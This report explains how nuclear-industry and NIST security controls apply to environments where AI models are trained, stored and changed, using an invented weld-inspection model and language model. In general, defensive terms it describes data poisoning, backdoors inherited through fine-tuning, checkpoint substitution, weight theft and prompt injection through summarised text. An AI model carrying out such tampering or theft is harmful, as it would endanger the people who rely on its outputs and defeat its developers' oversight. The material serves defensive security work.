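# Security controls for the environments in which AI models are trained, stored and changed

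## What the controls protect, and why trained systems are a special case

Security controls for a development environment are the permissions, barriers, procedures and records that govern who can access a digital system while engineers build it, and what they can do to it. Nuclear regulators expect such controls around the software that shuts down a reactor, and other safety-critical industries have similar controls. They are meant to ensure that the finished system does what its designers specified and nothing else, by preventing programmers from adding extra functions, whether by accident or on purpose.

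Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) need the same protection for trained models. A trained model gets most of its behaviour from its *weights*, numbers that a computer works out from examples during training. A large model has billions or even trillions of them. The environment that needs protection therefore includes, besides source code, the machines, files, accounts and people involved in producing the weights, the places where the weights are stored, and every route by which somebody could change them later.

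### The conventional assumption

Conventional controls rely on an assumption that engineers seldom state, which is that a digital system's behaviour changes only when someone changes its code or settings, apart from hardware faults. A company that restricts access to the code, has a second engineer review each change and keeps a record of every version therefore largely controls how the system behaves.

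The assumption runs through NRC's *Criteria for Use of Computers in Safety Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (2011), guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors. The agency defines two conditions there:

- A *secure development environment* exists when physical, logical and procedural controls, from the first concept to the last test, keep unwanted, unneeded or undocumented functions out of a safety system.
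- A *secure operational environment* exists when controls at the plant keep inadvertent access, and misbehaving equipment connected to the system, from making it less reliable.

The agency gives superfluous code as an example of what a secure development environment should keep out. A secure operational environment should cope with, for example, a technician who plugs a maintenance laptop into the wrong cabinet.

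Both definitions concern unwanted functions and unintended acts. A separate regulation covers deliberate attacks. The NRC reserves the term "cyber security" for measures against an adversary's malicious acts, and it states that the 2011 guidance does not address whether a system's protective features could thwart such an attack. The two categories still overlap, because the agency also says developers should keep out undocumented code such as "backdoor coding", and most backdoors are deliberate.

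The ideal is a system whose behaviour an engineer can work out in advance. NRC's *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (2022) is the draft of a later revision that replaces the 2011 text on secure environments with criteria from an engineering standard. It calls for systems that are "predictable" and "repeatable". A system is predictable if known relationships between its states and its required responses determine its output, so that the same inputs always give the same outputs. It is repeatable if its output stays consistent as long as the inputs and conditions do.

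### Where the assumption fails

Training sets the weights by a long series of small corrections. The computer runs the model on a batch of examples, measures how wrong the answers are, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In its simplest form, the step for a single weight *w* is

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × *g*

where *g* is the gradient, the rate at which the error grows as the weight grows, and *η* is the learning rate, a number that the developer picks. A training run repeats this step many thousands of times.

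The right-hand side of that formula is a reasonable list of what needs protecting. The old weight comes from earlier training, perhaps by another company. The learning rate comes from a settings file. The gradient depends on the model's code, but just as much on the training examples and on how the developer has defined "error". Changing the old weight, the learning rate, the examples or the definition of error produces a model that behaves differently, even if the code stays the same.

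*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats the same difficulty as a record-keeping problem. Developers can number the versions of their source code and trace where each came from. But the final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning, and records of how people collected and processed the data and trained the model fall short. The guidance extends NIST's general framework for secure software, which had no tasks for protecting training data or weights, by adding tasks for both.

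A company can lock a file of weights as firmly as any other file, and a digital fingerprint will show whether somebody has altered it. In that respect weights are like the settings a plant already controls, but the comparison is only partly right. The vocabulary can encourage engineers to treat the two as the same. Booth and colleagues class weights as "configuration parameters", and *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the need for consistent terms among the themes from NIST's discussions with practitioners.

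The review of changes does not carry over to trained models. An engineer who sees that a colleague has raised an alarm threshold from 80 to 90 degrees knows what the change will do. Nobody can read a changed weight that way, because developers usually cannot match a single parameter to a single trait. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* draws this contrast with ordinary code. The NRC had acknowledged a milder form of the problem by 2011, when it conceded that there may be no reliable way to find every behaviour of a commercial operating system whose supplier withholds the source code. The owner of a trained model can have all its weights and still lack a reliable way to find every behaviour.

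A small model with frozen weights can be "repeatable", in the NRC's terms, because it gives the same result for the same image, though it is not very "predictable", since no engineer knows the relationships that lead from the image to the result.

Some specialists think the difference is easy to exaggerate. Victoria Pillitteri of NIST told a workshop that AI systems are in many ways "just smart software", according to OODA Loop's *NIST's AI guidance pushes cybersecurity boundaries*. On that view, existing controls need adapting more than replacing, which seems correct for access rights, network security and the patching of known flaws. The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators take a similar but more cautious line in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024). They treat existing standards as the starting point, but acknowledge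 that these were written without AI in mind and expect developers to look for the gaps. The largest gaps are around the inputs that shape the weights and changes that a reviewer cannot read.

### Two invented cases

How much the gaps matter depends on the model. Two invented cases mark out the range; neither the plant nor the company exists.

The first is a weld-inspection model at a nuclear plant. Its 25 million weights, at four bytes each, take up about 100 megabytes. A contractor made it by further training a freely available image-recognition model on several thousand X-ray images of pipe welds, each labelled "sound" or "cracked" by a qualified inspector. The model marks images of suspect welds, and a human inspector examines every marked image but only a sample of the others. If the model fails to mark a cracked weld, a person might never check that weld.

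The second is a language model with a trillion weights (also called parameters), which take up about two terabytes at two bytes each. A company spent months training it on thousands of specialised chips. The company sells access over the internet and adjusts the model every few weeks, partly based on user feedback.

### The training pipeline, and what a person with access could alter

Each model comes out of a *training pipeline*: the data, code, tools, run settings and machines that together produce a set of weights.

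The contractor first gathers X-ray images, and the language-model company gathers text from the web, from publishers and from its own users. People or scripts then clean the material by removing duplicates, correcting labels and filtering out private details. Somebody with access to the weld images could relabel forty cracked welds as sound. This is data poisoning, which means putting chosen examples in training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer*, an introduction for security staff and developers, distinguishes this direct poisoning from indirect poisoning, in which an attacker plants material on public web pages and waits for a developer to collect it. An honest mistake, such as a bug in a labelling script, can do the same damage.

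The training code has two layers. Model code defines the model's structure, including the kinds of calculation it performs and their order. Developers write it themselves, and ordinary code review suits it well. It runs on a framework such as PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX, a large library that almost every developer takes from elsewhere. Frameworks include operations that send data across a network and read or write files. Google warns that an attacker could build these into the model's calculations and use them to steal passwords or training data. Some frameworks also let developers insert custom calculations into a model. If an attacker alters one that the model depends on, removing it may require retraining the whole model.

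*Run settings* are the choices outside the model code that steer a training run: the learning rate, the mixture of data sources, and the definition of error or reward. An engineer can change the model without touching any code by doubling the share of one data source. The order of the training examples also affects the model. Schneier's *Manipulating Machine-Learning Systems through the Order of the Training Data* repeats an older example in which a dishonest developer trains a credit-scoring model on data that fairly represent the whole population, but starts with ten rich men and ten poor women. These first examples bias what the model learns afterwards, and an auditor who inspected only the data would find nothing wrong.

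The arithmetic runs on *accelerators*, chips built for large numbers of parallel calculations. Training the weld model takes one or two of them an afternoon. The language model takes thousands, spread across many machines that constantly exchange data. Anyone who administers those machines can usually replace the system software under the framework. They can also read the weights during training unless the hardware encrypts its memory.

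Hardware will fail during a run that lasts months, so the training program periodically saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights from which the run can resume. Google notes that checkpoints typically hold only numbers, with no record of their origin. Someone with write access to the checkpoint folder could substitute a different file, and training would continue from it, while read access alone would be enough to steal a nearly finished model. When the run ends, the developers choose one checkpoint, usually the latest but sometimes an earlier one that scored better, and often convert it to another file format before storing it for use. Google refers to a scenario in which a single model infected the conversion environment, which then produced corrupted models.

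Developers evaluate the weights to decide whether they are good enough to use. They keep part of the data out of training and test the model on it. Somebody who slipped those test images into the training set would make the weld model look better than it is, because it would be tested on welds it had already been trained on. With language models, people also rate the answers, and their ratings are used in the next round of training. Raters who consistently reward wrong answers can therefore steer the model without any access to the developer's computers beyond the rating screen.

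*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. It may change all the weights or only some, or it may leave the original file alone and add a small separate set of weights, an *adapter*, that changes how the larger model behaves. Fine-tuning costs much less than the first training, so more people tend to have the means and the permission to do it. Its side effects are hard to foresee. The computer scientist James Zou, in Scientific American, compares it to gene editing, where a change made for one purpose can have effects elsewhere. A fine-tuned model can also inherit faults from the original, such as a backdoor, which is a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. If somebody had put a backdoor into the public image model from which the contractor started, the weld model might still have it.

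The last step is serving, when the model is put into use. The language model stays on the company's servers, and customers send it requests. The weld model is shipped as a file inside the inspection software on a plant computer. In either case, someone could swap the model file during deployment. They could also leave the weights alone and change something around them, such as the score above which the inspection software marks a weld as suspect. That score is an ordinary software setting, and conventional controls cover it well.

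### Tampering, theft and unrecorded change

Access to the pipeline can lead to tampering, theft, and changes that nobody recorded or approved. Booth and colleagues cover intentional changes, inadvertent changes and theft in a single practice, which makes sense for a checklist because one careless grant of access can permit all three. But these harms leave different signs, and different controls catch them.

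Tampering is deliberate alteration, and tests may not reveal it. A weld-inspection model with a backdoor can score as well as a clean one on every image that lacks the trigger.

Stealing a model leaves the original unchanged, so no test of the model will reveal the theft. Theft also falls outside both of the NRC's 2011 definitions, which concern what a safety system does at the plant, because a copy on somebody else's computer does not affect that. A thief may not need to get inside, since Google warns that outsiders who send a served model enough requests could work back towards its weights from the answers.

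Unrecorded changes are usually well meant. Suppose an engineer retrains the weld model on last month's images, sees its accuracy rise and installs the new version without recording the change. The new model may well be better, but the plant's test results are for the old one. CNSC, ONR and NRC warn that earlier confirmation of performance can quickly become obsolete when a system adapts to new data, and they doubt that testing alone can give significant assurance about most AI systems. If they are right, rerunning the old tests would not fully solve the problem, because part of the case for trusting a model is the record of how it was made.

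Changing how a model is used can do similar harm even if its weights stay the same. The same regulators give the example of a weld-inspection model that a plant transfers from one type of metal weld to another in different surroundings. Whether the model still works depends on the data used to build it, and the file's fingerprint will match whether it works or not.

For the hypothetical weld-inspection model, integrity matters most. Theft would cost the contractor some money and give an attacker a copy to practise on. The danger to the plant is that the model passes a cracked pipe as sound, which could result from tampering, a labelling error or an unapproved retraining.

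The language-model company has to worry about theft as well. A thief who copies the two terabytes gets the result of months of computing without paying for it, and can run the model without the company's filters and usage limits. The thief can also fine-tune it to remove restrictions that the company trained in, and the company cannot recall the copy. Integrity remains just as important, since a backdoor in the served model would reach every customer at once. The two concerns sometimes conflict, because spare copies of each checkpoint help the company recover from tampering but also give a thief more places to steal the model from.

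## What nuclear and other safety rules require of the development environment

Nuclear regulators wrote their rules for conventional software, but many of the requirements would also protect the weld contractor's images, settings and weights. The NRC's 2011 guidance, Regulatory Guide 1.152, Revision 3, is the best place to start because it covers a system's development phase by phase.

An NRC regulatory guide describes one method that NRC staff will accept for meeting the regulations, but a plant's owner may use another method that meets them. The regulations themselves are binding and require, among other things, that protection systems be highly reliable and that owners have measures for checking each design.

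The guide covers only computers in safety systems, such as those that shut down a reactor. It probably would not cover the weld model, which advises a human inspector, and the NRC does not regulate the language-model company. The weld model's developers and the language-model company could still use the guide as a template. The guide might also apply to a trained model that performs no safety function, because the NRC treats all software on a computer that performs one as part of the safety system. An engineer who installed a model on such a computer only to watch for odd readings would have to meet every requirement for safety software.

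### The five phases that the NRC reviews

The NRC divides a system's life into nine phases. When an owner applies for a licence or an amendment, the NRC reviews the first five: concepts, requirements, design, implementation and test. The plant's other programmes cover installation, operation, maintenance and retirement. If an outside vendor develops the system, the owner should require a secure development environment in the purchase specification, which is how these expectations would apply to the weld contractor. This division fits trained models less well than software that a vendor finishes before delivery, because an engineer who retrains a model at the plant is developing it again during what the NRC calls maintenance.

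**Concepts.** The owner assesses how inadvertent access, or undesirable behaviour by connected equipment, could make the system less reliable at any point in its life, and what might threaten the development environment. The results determine which protective features the design needs. At this stage the NRC also rules out remote access to the safety system, which it defines as access from a computer in an area with less physical security than the system itself. Encrypting the connection makes no difference. If the weld contractor applied the same rule to training, nobody could start a run or correct a label from home. That would be easier for a small firm to accept than for a company whose engineers adjust a trillion-parameter model every few weeks.

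**Requirements.** The NRC wants developers to keep out unnecessary requirements from the start, because they tend to produce unnecessary code. It also expects a check that the requirements for security features are correct, complete, accurate, testable and consistent. Completeness is hard to achieve for a trained model. "Mark every cracked weld" is testable, but it doesn't fully define what a crack looks like, and the labelled images supply the rest of the definition. A wrong label is therefore in effect an error in the requirements, but a requirements review would not normally cover the labels.

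In the design phase, each security requirement becomes a *configuration item*, meaning something whose exact version the developer records and changes only with approval. These items cover physical and logical access, use of the system's services, and links to other systems. Where the first assessment shows a need, the designer should combine passwords with a smart card or a fingerprint. The NRC also refers designers to its separate guidance on attacks, which would put safety systems at the most protected level of the plant's network and let data flow out of them but not in. Hardware should enforce this one-way flow, for example with a *data diode*, a link that can physically carry signals in only one direction.

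A diode that only lets data out suits a power plant, where the main fear is a false command coming in. A company that wants to keep its model weights secret worries more about data getting out. It cannot simply reverse the diode, because a model that customers use has to send them answers.

In the implementation phase, programmers turn the design into code and should be able to show that the translation is correct and complete. The NRC expects testing, "such as scanning", for undocumented functions that could allow unauthorised access or make the system behave outside its requirements. The developer removes any hidden function or at least addresses it in a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part could fail and trace the results. If the system uses a commercial operating system whose source code is secret, the developer instead has to make sure that the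 operating system's features do not undermine the protections around it.

**Test.** Each protective feature must do its job without making the safety system less reliable. Testers also check the hardware, the external communication devices and their settings for unauthorised pathways. The NRC tells them to look closely at features that the original manufacturer built in, such as a maintenance port that the buyer didn't order. This kind of test also works on machines used to train AI models.

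### What changed in 2023

Revision 4 of the guide came out in July 2023. For secure environments, the NRC now relies, with some clarifications, on IEEE 7-4.3.2-2016, an engineering standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The standard covers any device that relies on software instructions or programmable logic to do its job (IEEE, 2016). A computer running a trained model fits that description, although most of the model's behaviour comes from numbers that are neither instructions nor logic in the usual sense.

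The draft that the NRC released for public comment a few months earlier gives the staff's reading of the standard. Owners should assess the development and operational environments for vulnerabilities, then choose measures or design features to address them. The staff added that owners should receive, store, stage and test a finished device in a secure environment, because it may sit in a warehouse for months before installation. This applies almost unchanged to the weld model. Checking the file's digital fingerprint on arrival, and again just before installation, would reveal any alteration in between, provided the contractor sent the original fingerprint by a separate route.

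The draft also discourages owners from building security features into the safety system. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an outside panel that advises the NRC, had pressed for this. In *Proposed Draft Regulatory Guide 1.152, Revision 4* (2022), the panel objected to active virus detection that can prevent safety software from running normally. Such a program also depends on an up-to-date list of known viruses. A false alarm at the wrong moment could, in principle, block a command to shut down the reactor. The panel listed other protections, including one-way hardware links, logic fixed at the factory and a secure start-up procedure.

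The NRC's staff largely agreed. Their reply, *Staff Response to ACRS Letter, Dated December 21, 2022* (2023), contains new wording under which owners should avoid putting security features directly into safety systems and must never let such features impair a safety function. The staff also named one-way hardware as an acceptable way to prevent unauthorised electronic access.

Developers of AI systems face a similar choice when they add a filter for suspicious inputs. If the contractor put one inside the inspection software and it wrongly rejected an X-ray image, the weld might not be inspected at all. A separate filter that sends every rejected image to a human inspector avoids this.

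Some of the draft's other protections would do less for a trained model. The NRC describes a *watchdog timer*, a separate device that a working processor must keep resetting. If the processor locks up, the timer runs out and puts the system's output into a safe state chosen in advance. That would catch a frozen inspection program, but not a model that passes a cracked weld as sound, because the processor would still be resetting the timer. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards relies more on the arrangement of the whole system, with several independent divisions and a manual backup that needs no software. The nearest equivalent in the weld case is the inspector who examines a sample of the images that the model did not mark.

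### Rules on deliberate attack

The regulation 10 CFR 73.54 requires plant owners to protect their digital systems from attackers. It covers systems that perform safety, security or emergency-preparedness functions, along with supporting equipment whose failure would harm those functions. The NRC summarises these attacks as ones that would alter or destroy data or software, compromise their integrity or confidentiality, block access to systems, or interfere with their operation. Owners must be ready for attackers up to and including the *design basis threat*, the strongest attacker the rules require a plant to withstand.

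This regulation covers confidentiality, so it is broader than the 2011 definitions of a secure environment, which leave out theft. But it protects information because an attacker could use it against the plant. A model's commercial value, which is most of what the language-model company stands to lose, is not a reason for protection under the regulation.

Regulatory Guide 5.71 describes an acceptable way to comply with 10 CFR 73.54. The NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023) announced the guide's current revision. Its appendices list technical, operational and management controls, including some for suppliers. An owner has to satisfy both the safety rules and the security rules, but different reviewers apply them. If a licence application describes features meant to stop attackers, the licensing review covers only whether those features could harm the safety system.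 The NRC judges compliance with 10 CFR 73.54 under a separate programme. A developer could therefore pass the licensing review with a feature that is safe but stops few attackers. An NRC report on "security by design" recommends building security into every phase of development, partly because this leaves attackers fewer openings.

A newer regulation, 10 CFR 73.110, ties the amount of protection to the damage an attack could do. According to its opening words in eCFR's *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, it applies to plants licensed under Part 53 whose owners choose it. Part 53 is an optional licensing route for reactors of many types, with an effective date of 29 April 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. The first draft of the accompanying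 guide, NRC's *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2024), covered only Part 53 plants. The second draft, NRC's *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), also covers plants licensed under the two older routes.

The new regulation is concerned with two consequences. One is a release of radioactive material that gives people outside the plant more than a set dose. The other is damage to the digital equipment behind the plant's physical security, which could help somebody steal nuclear material. To find out how much protection a system needs, the owner works through up to three tiers of analysis:

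1. At the facility level, the owner uses existing safety and security assessments to see whether the plant's design already prevents both consequences, whatever an attacker does to the computers.
2. At the function level, the owner studies how an attacker could reach important functions and closes the routes by simple, fixed means, such as banning wireless devices or installing a data diode.
3. At the system level, the owner traces detailed attack steps against whatever remains exposed and adds active measures, such as intrusion detection.

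The work stops as soon as the owner can show that an attack cannot cause either consequence. If the plant's safety analysis shows that emergency cooling would keep the dose below the limit even if a pipe burst, the owner might stop at the first tier and give the weld model hardly any protection.

The NRC's draft gives a reason not to take that shortcut. Passive structures and analogue equipment can avoid cyber risks, but only if nobody relies on digital equipment to maintain them. In the draft's example, an attacker compromises a digital calibration tool in the supply chain, and the tool then miscalibrates an analogue system. The same reasoning should apply to the weld model, because a pipe is a passive structure and the model is digital equipment that helps maintain it.

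The draft names AI as one of several "novel technologies", alongside remote and autonomous operation. If a plant's security architecture supports any of them, the owner needs to use both the second and third tiers to confirm that the architecture is sufficient. The draft also allows more remote access than the 2011 guide did for safety systems. The NRC accepts that some tasks may require remote access, but the owner needs to set out the conditions for it and close the wired and wireless routes an attacker could use.

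The NRC also warns that an attack during development may leave no observable trace, and that routes that are closed to attackers at the plant may be open at a supplier's site. For components that could cause severe harm, it suggests direct, formal contracts with every supplier. Such measures would protect the weld model where it is most exposed, because the contractor employs most of the people who could alter its training.

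Industrial control and aviation have comparable rules but assign the duties differently. IEC 62443-4-1 applies to the company that develops a product, and is part of a series on industrial control systems that the NRC considered for its 2026 draft. It sets requirements for the whole development process, from security requirements and design to testing, flaw reports and updates, including a requirement to protect the product during development. DO-326A, an American aviation standard with a European equivalent, ED-202A, applies to a company seeking approval for an aircraft design. It covers deliberate electronic interference that could make an aircraft unsafe, and leaves accidental faults to other standards. It scales the work to the effect on the aircraft, much as 10 CFR 73.110 does for a reactor. IEC 62443-4-1 would be easier for an AI developer to adapt, because its requirements would apply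 to the organisation that trains the model and do not depend on a particular plant or aircraft.

### Which requirements carry over to training

The table compares the main requirements with what a developer of trained models can do. The third column is a judgement about the two invented cases.

| Requirement | Usual means | Does it carry over to training? | What must replace or supplement it |
|---|---|---|---|
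| Assess weaknesses before designing | List access routes and connected equipment | Yes | A longer list that includes training data, run settings, starting weights and the people who rate answers |
| No remote access from less secure areas | Locked rooms, no outside connections | Yes for the weld model; difficult for a large company | Separate rules for people who can read or change weights and people who only run experiments |
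| No unneeded functions | Short requirements, removal of unused code | Only for the code around the model | A narrower model, or outside limits on what it can receive and do |
| Correct translation of design into code | Trace each requirement to the code that meets it | No, because no group of weights matches a requirement | Review of the data and labels, with tests on images kept out of training |
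| Scan for undocumented functions | Automatic scans and code review | No for weights; yes for code | Records of how the developer made the model, behavioural tests and an independent check on its answers |
| Show that bought-in software is reliable | Operating experience, supplier's tests | Partly | A fixed and recorded copy, fresh tests after fine-tuning and limits around the model |
| Test for unauthorised pathways | Inspect ports, links and settings | Yes | The same tests, extended to data feeds and checkpoint folders |
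| Secure storage before installation | Locked stores, controlled handling | Yes | A fingerprint check on the weights file |
| Keep security features out of the safety system | Separate hardware, one-way links | Yes | Filters that send doubtful cases to a person |
| Repeatable output | Fixed software, tests with known inputs | Usually for a finished model; seldom for large training runs | Detailed run records, and retraining as a check where the model is small enough |
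| No outside message can redirect the processor | Strict separation of data and instructions | Yes for the weld model; no for a language model | Permissions that other software enforces |

The last row comes from a rule in the Revision 4 draft about messages between parts of a safety system. The NRC does not want any received message to be able to make a processor switch to a new sequence of instructions. The weld model meets this easily because it performs the same calculation on every image. A language model reads its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so a sentence in a document it is summarising can change what it does next.

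### Why no scan can list a model's hidden functions

Ordinary software has distinct parts, so a scanner can follow each branch of the program, list the functions, and flag any that no requirement explains, such as a routine that runs only when a particular password is entered. A model's weights can't be separated into functions this way. The weld model puts every image through the same long series of multiplications and additions, and a backdoor would be spread over weights that the model also uses for its legitimate task. Researchers have built tools that look for certain kinds of backdoor, but a clean result does not account for everything the model can do.

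Testing every possible input is out of the question. Even a small greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, can take 256 to the power of 10,000 forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Testers have to work with a sample, and there is a simple formula for what a sample can prove. If a model misses cracked welds at a rate *p*, the chance that it gets *n* randomly chosen ones all right is

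(1 − *p*)^*n*

Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A model that finds all the cracks in 3,000 random images therefore has, with 95 per cent confidence, a miss rate below about 0.1 per cent. But this bound applies only to images drawn from the same source as the test images, so it gives no assurance about images that contain a backdoor's trigger.

Trained models are at odds with a long-standing NRC position. In 2011 the NRC declined to accept numerical reliability goals as the sole way to meet its regulations on safety computers. It based its acceptance on deterministic criteria and treated reliability figures as a source of added confidence. Reliability figures are usually the main evidence for a trained model, because the deterministic criteria require a design that an engineer can inspect. A developer can partly compensate by controlling and recording everything that went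 into the model. The people who rely on the model's answers also need a way to catch wrong ones.

Unneeded functions create a similar problem, even if nobody hid them. In its 2026 draft, the NRC wants designers to eliminate functions that a system does not need, or else disable them, or prevent their use if neither is practical. A company that buys access to the language model to summarise invoices also gets its ability to write software and discuss chemistry. The developer cannot delete those abilities the way a programmer deletes a module. Further training can make the model less likely to use them, but a developer who needs more certainty has to prevent their use with limits outside the model.

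### Why training is harder to repeat than inference

Running a finished model on new inputs, called *inference*, is easier to make repeatable than training because of the way computers round numbers. Single precision, a common format, keeps only about seven significant digits, so the order of an addition can affect the result. For example, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0 in single precision, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 100,000,000 from itself before adding the 1 gives 1.

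Accelerators split long sums among many small processors and may combine the parts in whatever order they finish. The contractor can make the weld model give the same image the same score every time by fixing the software version, the chip and the order of operations. Repeatable output is harder to get from the language model because its servers handle customers' requests in groups, and the size of a group can change the order of the sums. The company may also have set the model to choose its words partly at random.

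Small rounding differences accumulate during training, because a difference in one step affects every later step. The starting weights and the order of the examples are often random too. A developer can keep the random choices the same in every run and do the sums in a set order, but this usually slows training.

Repeating a training run is one of the few direct ways to check how a model was made. If the weld contractor hands over the images, code, settings and starting weights, a second firm can repeat the afternoon's training on the same type of chip and compare fingerprints. A match would show that those inputs produced the delivered file, but not that the inputs were sound, since repeating the run on poisoned images gives the same poisoned model.

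The language-model company cannot offer that check in practice. A second run would take months of computing, and the first one probably included hardware failures and restarts that nobody could reproduce exactly. The company therefore has to rely on records made during the first run, which are only as trustworthy as the people and machines that produced them.

### Pretrained models as bought-in software

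The contractor started from a free image-recognition model. Under the 2011 guidance, this model looks like a commercial operating system, in that the developer needs it but cannot fully inspect it. For such components, the NRC suggests relying on purchased functions that have been tested and used in operation, and making sure that the component cannot undermine the protections around it.

The second suggestion works for a pretrained model. The contractor can run it on a computer without a network connection and give it permission only to read an image and return a score. Whatever is hidden in the weights, the model then cannot open a connection or alter another program, though it can still return a wrong score.

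Operating experience helps less. Thousands of users may have run the public model without trouble, but they used it to recognise animals and cars. Fine-tuning then changed its weights, so the weld model is a new product with no operating history of its own. Good experience with the original is still some evidence, mainly that the file runs without crashing.

Most commercial software is hard to review because vendors keep the source code secret. If a vendor will not release it, the NRC suggests in its 2026 draft that the vendor run the analysis and hand over edited results, or let the owner review the code under a non-disclosure agreement. Both options depend on the vendor having code it can read, and the publisher of a pretrained model has no readable version to share. The publisher may be able to describe the training data, which would be worth asking for, but free models often come without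 a contract, so nobody is obliged to reply. Following the suggestion of a formal contract with every supplier would rule out such a model for the most critical uses.

The NRC warned in 2011 that buying from two manufacturers does not guarantee independence, because both may use the same processor or operating system. It also cited experience showing that separate programs written from the same requirements can fail in the same way. A plant that bought a second weld model as a cross-check would face both problems if both contractors had started from the same public model or trained on the same labelled images. The owner should find out where the second model's starting weights and labels came from before counting it as a safeguard.

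The contractor could avoid the pretrained model by training from random starting weights. That would remove one unknown supplier, but the resulting model might miss more cracks because it would have only several thousand images to learn from. Inspectors use the tool every day, so a known loss of accuracy could easily do more harm than a possible backdoor.

### Whether the existing rules are enough

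The NRC has reviewed its own rules for gaps around AI and found the framework generally sufficient. But in a 2024 paper, the NRC and the Canadian and UK regulators judged that AI standards for nuclear use give too little assurance where the consequences of failure are high. The findings may differ because they concern different layers of the rules. Regulations set goals, such as high reliability, that can apply to a trained model as well as to any other technology. Standards and guides supply the methods for showing that a system meets those goals, and several of those methods depend on code that people can read. An owner could therefore know exactly what the regulations require and still have no accepted way to prove that a model complies.

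The NRC's more recent actions suggest that it thinks the methods need more work. Washington Technology's *NRC seeks research foundation for AI regulation in nuclear plants* (2026) reports that the agency has asked for bids on a research contract about AI and cybersecurity at reactors. According to the solicitation, AI "will potentially require new cybersecurity regulatory guidance" and a new technical basis for it. The UK regulator has also received outside advice, in a March 2026 report by the safety consultancy Adelard.

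The winning contractor will first inventory how plants use or plan to use AI. It will then analyse the particular cybersecurity risks and map them against Regulatory Guide 5.71. Plants that want to install a trained model before that work is finished will have to do the mapping themselves and defend it to the regulator case by case.

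## Listing the assets and choosing how strongly to protect them

Anyone who does that mapping, for a plant or for an AI company, first has to know what needs protecting and from whom. The work has four steps:

1. List the assets, meaning everything whose alteration, theft or disappearance would do harm, and note where every copy is.
2. Rate each asset for the harm that would follow from tampering, from theft and from loss.
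3. Name the strongest attacker that the owner means to resist.
4. Choose a level of protection to match that attacker.

### Listing and rating the assets

The list for a trained model should include its training data, code, run settings, checkpoints, adapters and evaluation sets. It should also include signing keys and know-how, which are easier to overlook. A *signing key* is a secret number that a developer uses to mark a file as approved, so anyone who steals it can make an altered model look genuine. Know-how is what the staff have learned about training good models, and much of it may exist only in their heads. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also counts a model's outputs as an asset, because a competitor with enough of them can train an imitation.

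The ratings below are judgements about the two invented cases. "High" means that people could get hurt, or that the owner could not repair the damage at a bearable cost. "Moderate" means serious but repairable damage, and "low" means little cost or delay.

| Asset | Weld: tampering | Weld: theft | Weld: loss | Language: tampering | Language: theft | Language: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and labels | High | Low | Moderate | High | Moderate | Moderate |
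| Training code | High | Low | Low | High | High | Moderate |
| Run settings | High | Low | Low | High | High | Moderate |
| Checkpoints and final weights | High | Moderate | Low | High | High | High |
| Adapters | None used | None used | None used | High | Moderate | Low |
| Signing keys | High | High | Moderate | High | High | Moderate |
| Evaluation sets | High | Moderate | Moderate | High | Moderate | Moderate |
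| Know-how | Low | Low | Moderate | Low | High | Moderate |

An input needs at least as high a rating for tampering as the thing it can silently change. The weld labels therefore need the same tampering rating as the finished weights, even though a spreadsheet of labels looks harmless. An input can have a lower rating for theft, because somebody who steals the weld images still has to train a model on them. An adapter is also worth less to a thief than the language model's weights, because it does nothing without them.

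The loss rating depends mostly on how long an asset would take to remake, so the finished weights rate low for the weld model and high for the language model. The theft rating for evaluation sets is based on the risk that stolen test questions end up in someone's training data.

### The attackers and the matching levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, from the American research organisation RAND (2024), sorts attackers into a widely cited scale of five *operational capacities*, OC1 to OC5, based on their people, time, money and existing access. Each capacity has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, that should withstand it.

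| Level | Attacker it should withstand | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an employee with access | Up to $1 million |
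| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion |

The budget grows tenfold between OC3 and OC4 but a hundredfold between OC4 and OC5, so a company that comfortably exceeds SL4 may still be far from SL5. RAND also describes SL5 more tentatively, saying that an SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

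RAND put insiders in OC3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a criminal syndicate, although the two defences only partly overlap. SL2 does not cover insiders, which matters even to a small firm like the weld contractor.

### How RAND judged what attackers can do

To work out what each level needs, RAND listed 38 *attack vectors*, or ways of getting closer to a model's weights, in nine categories. An attacker might exploit outdated software, bribe an employee, break in with weapons, or read the faint electromagnetic signals that computers give off. Some vectors are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND included a vector if it found a real attack that used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to non-public cases.

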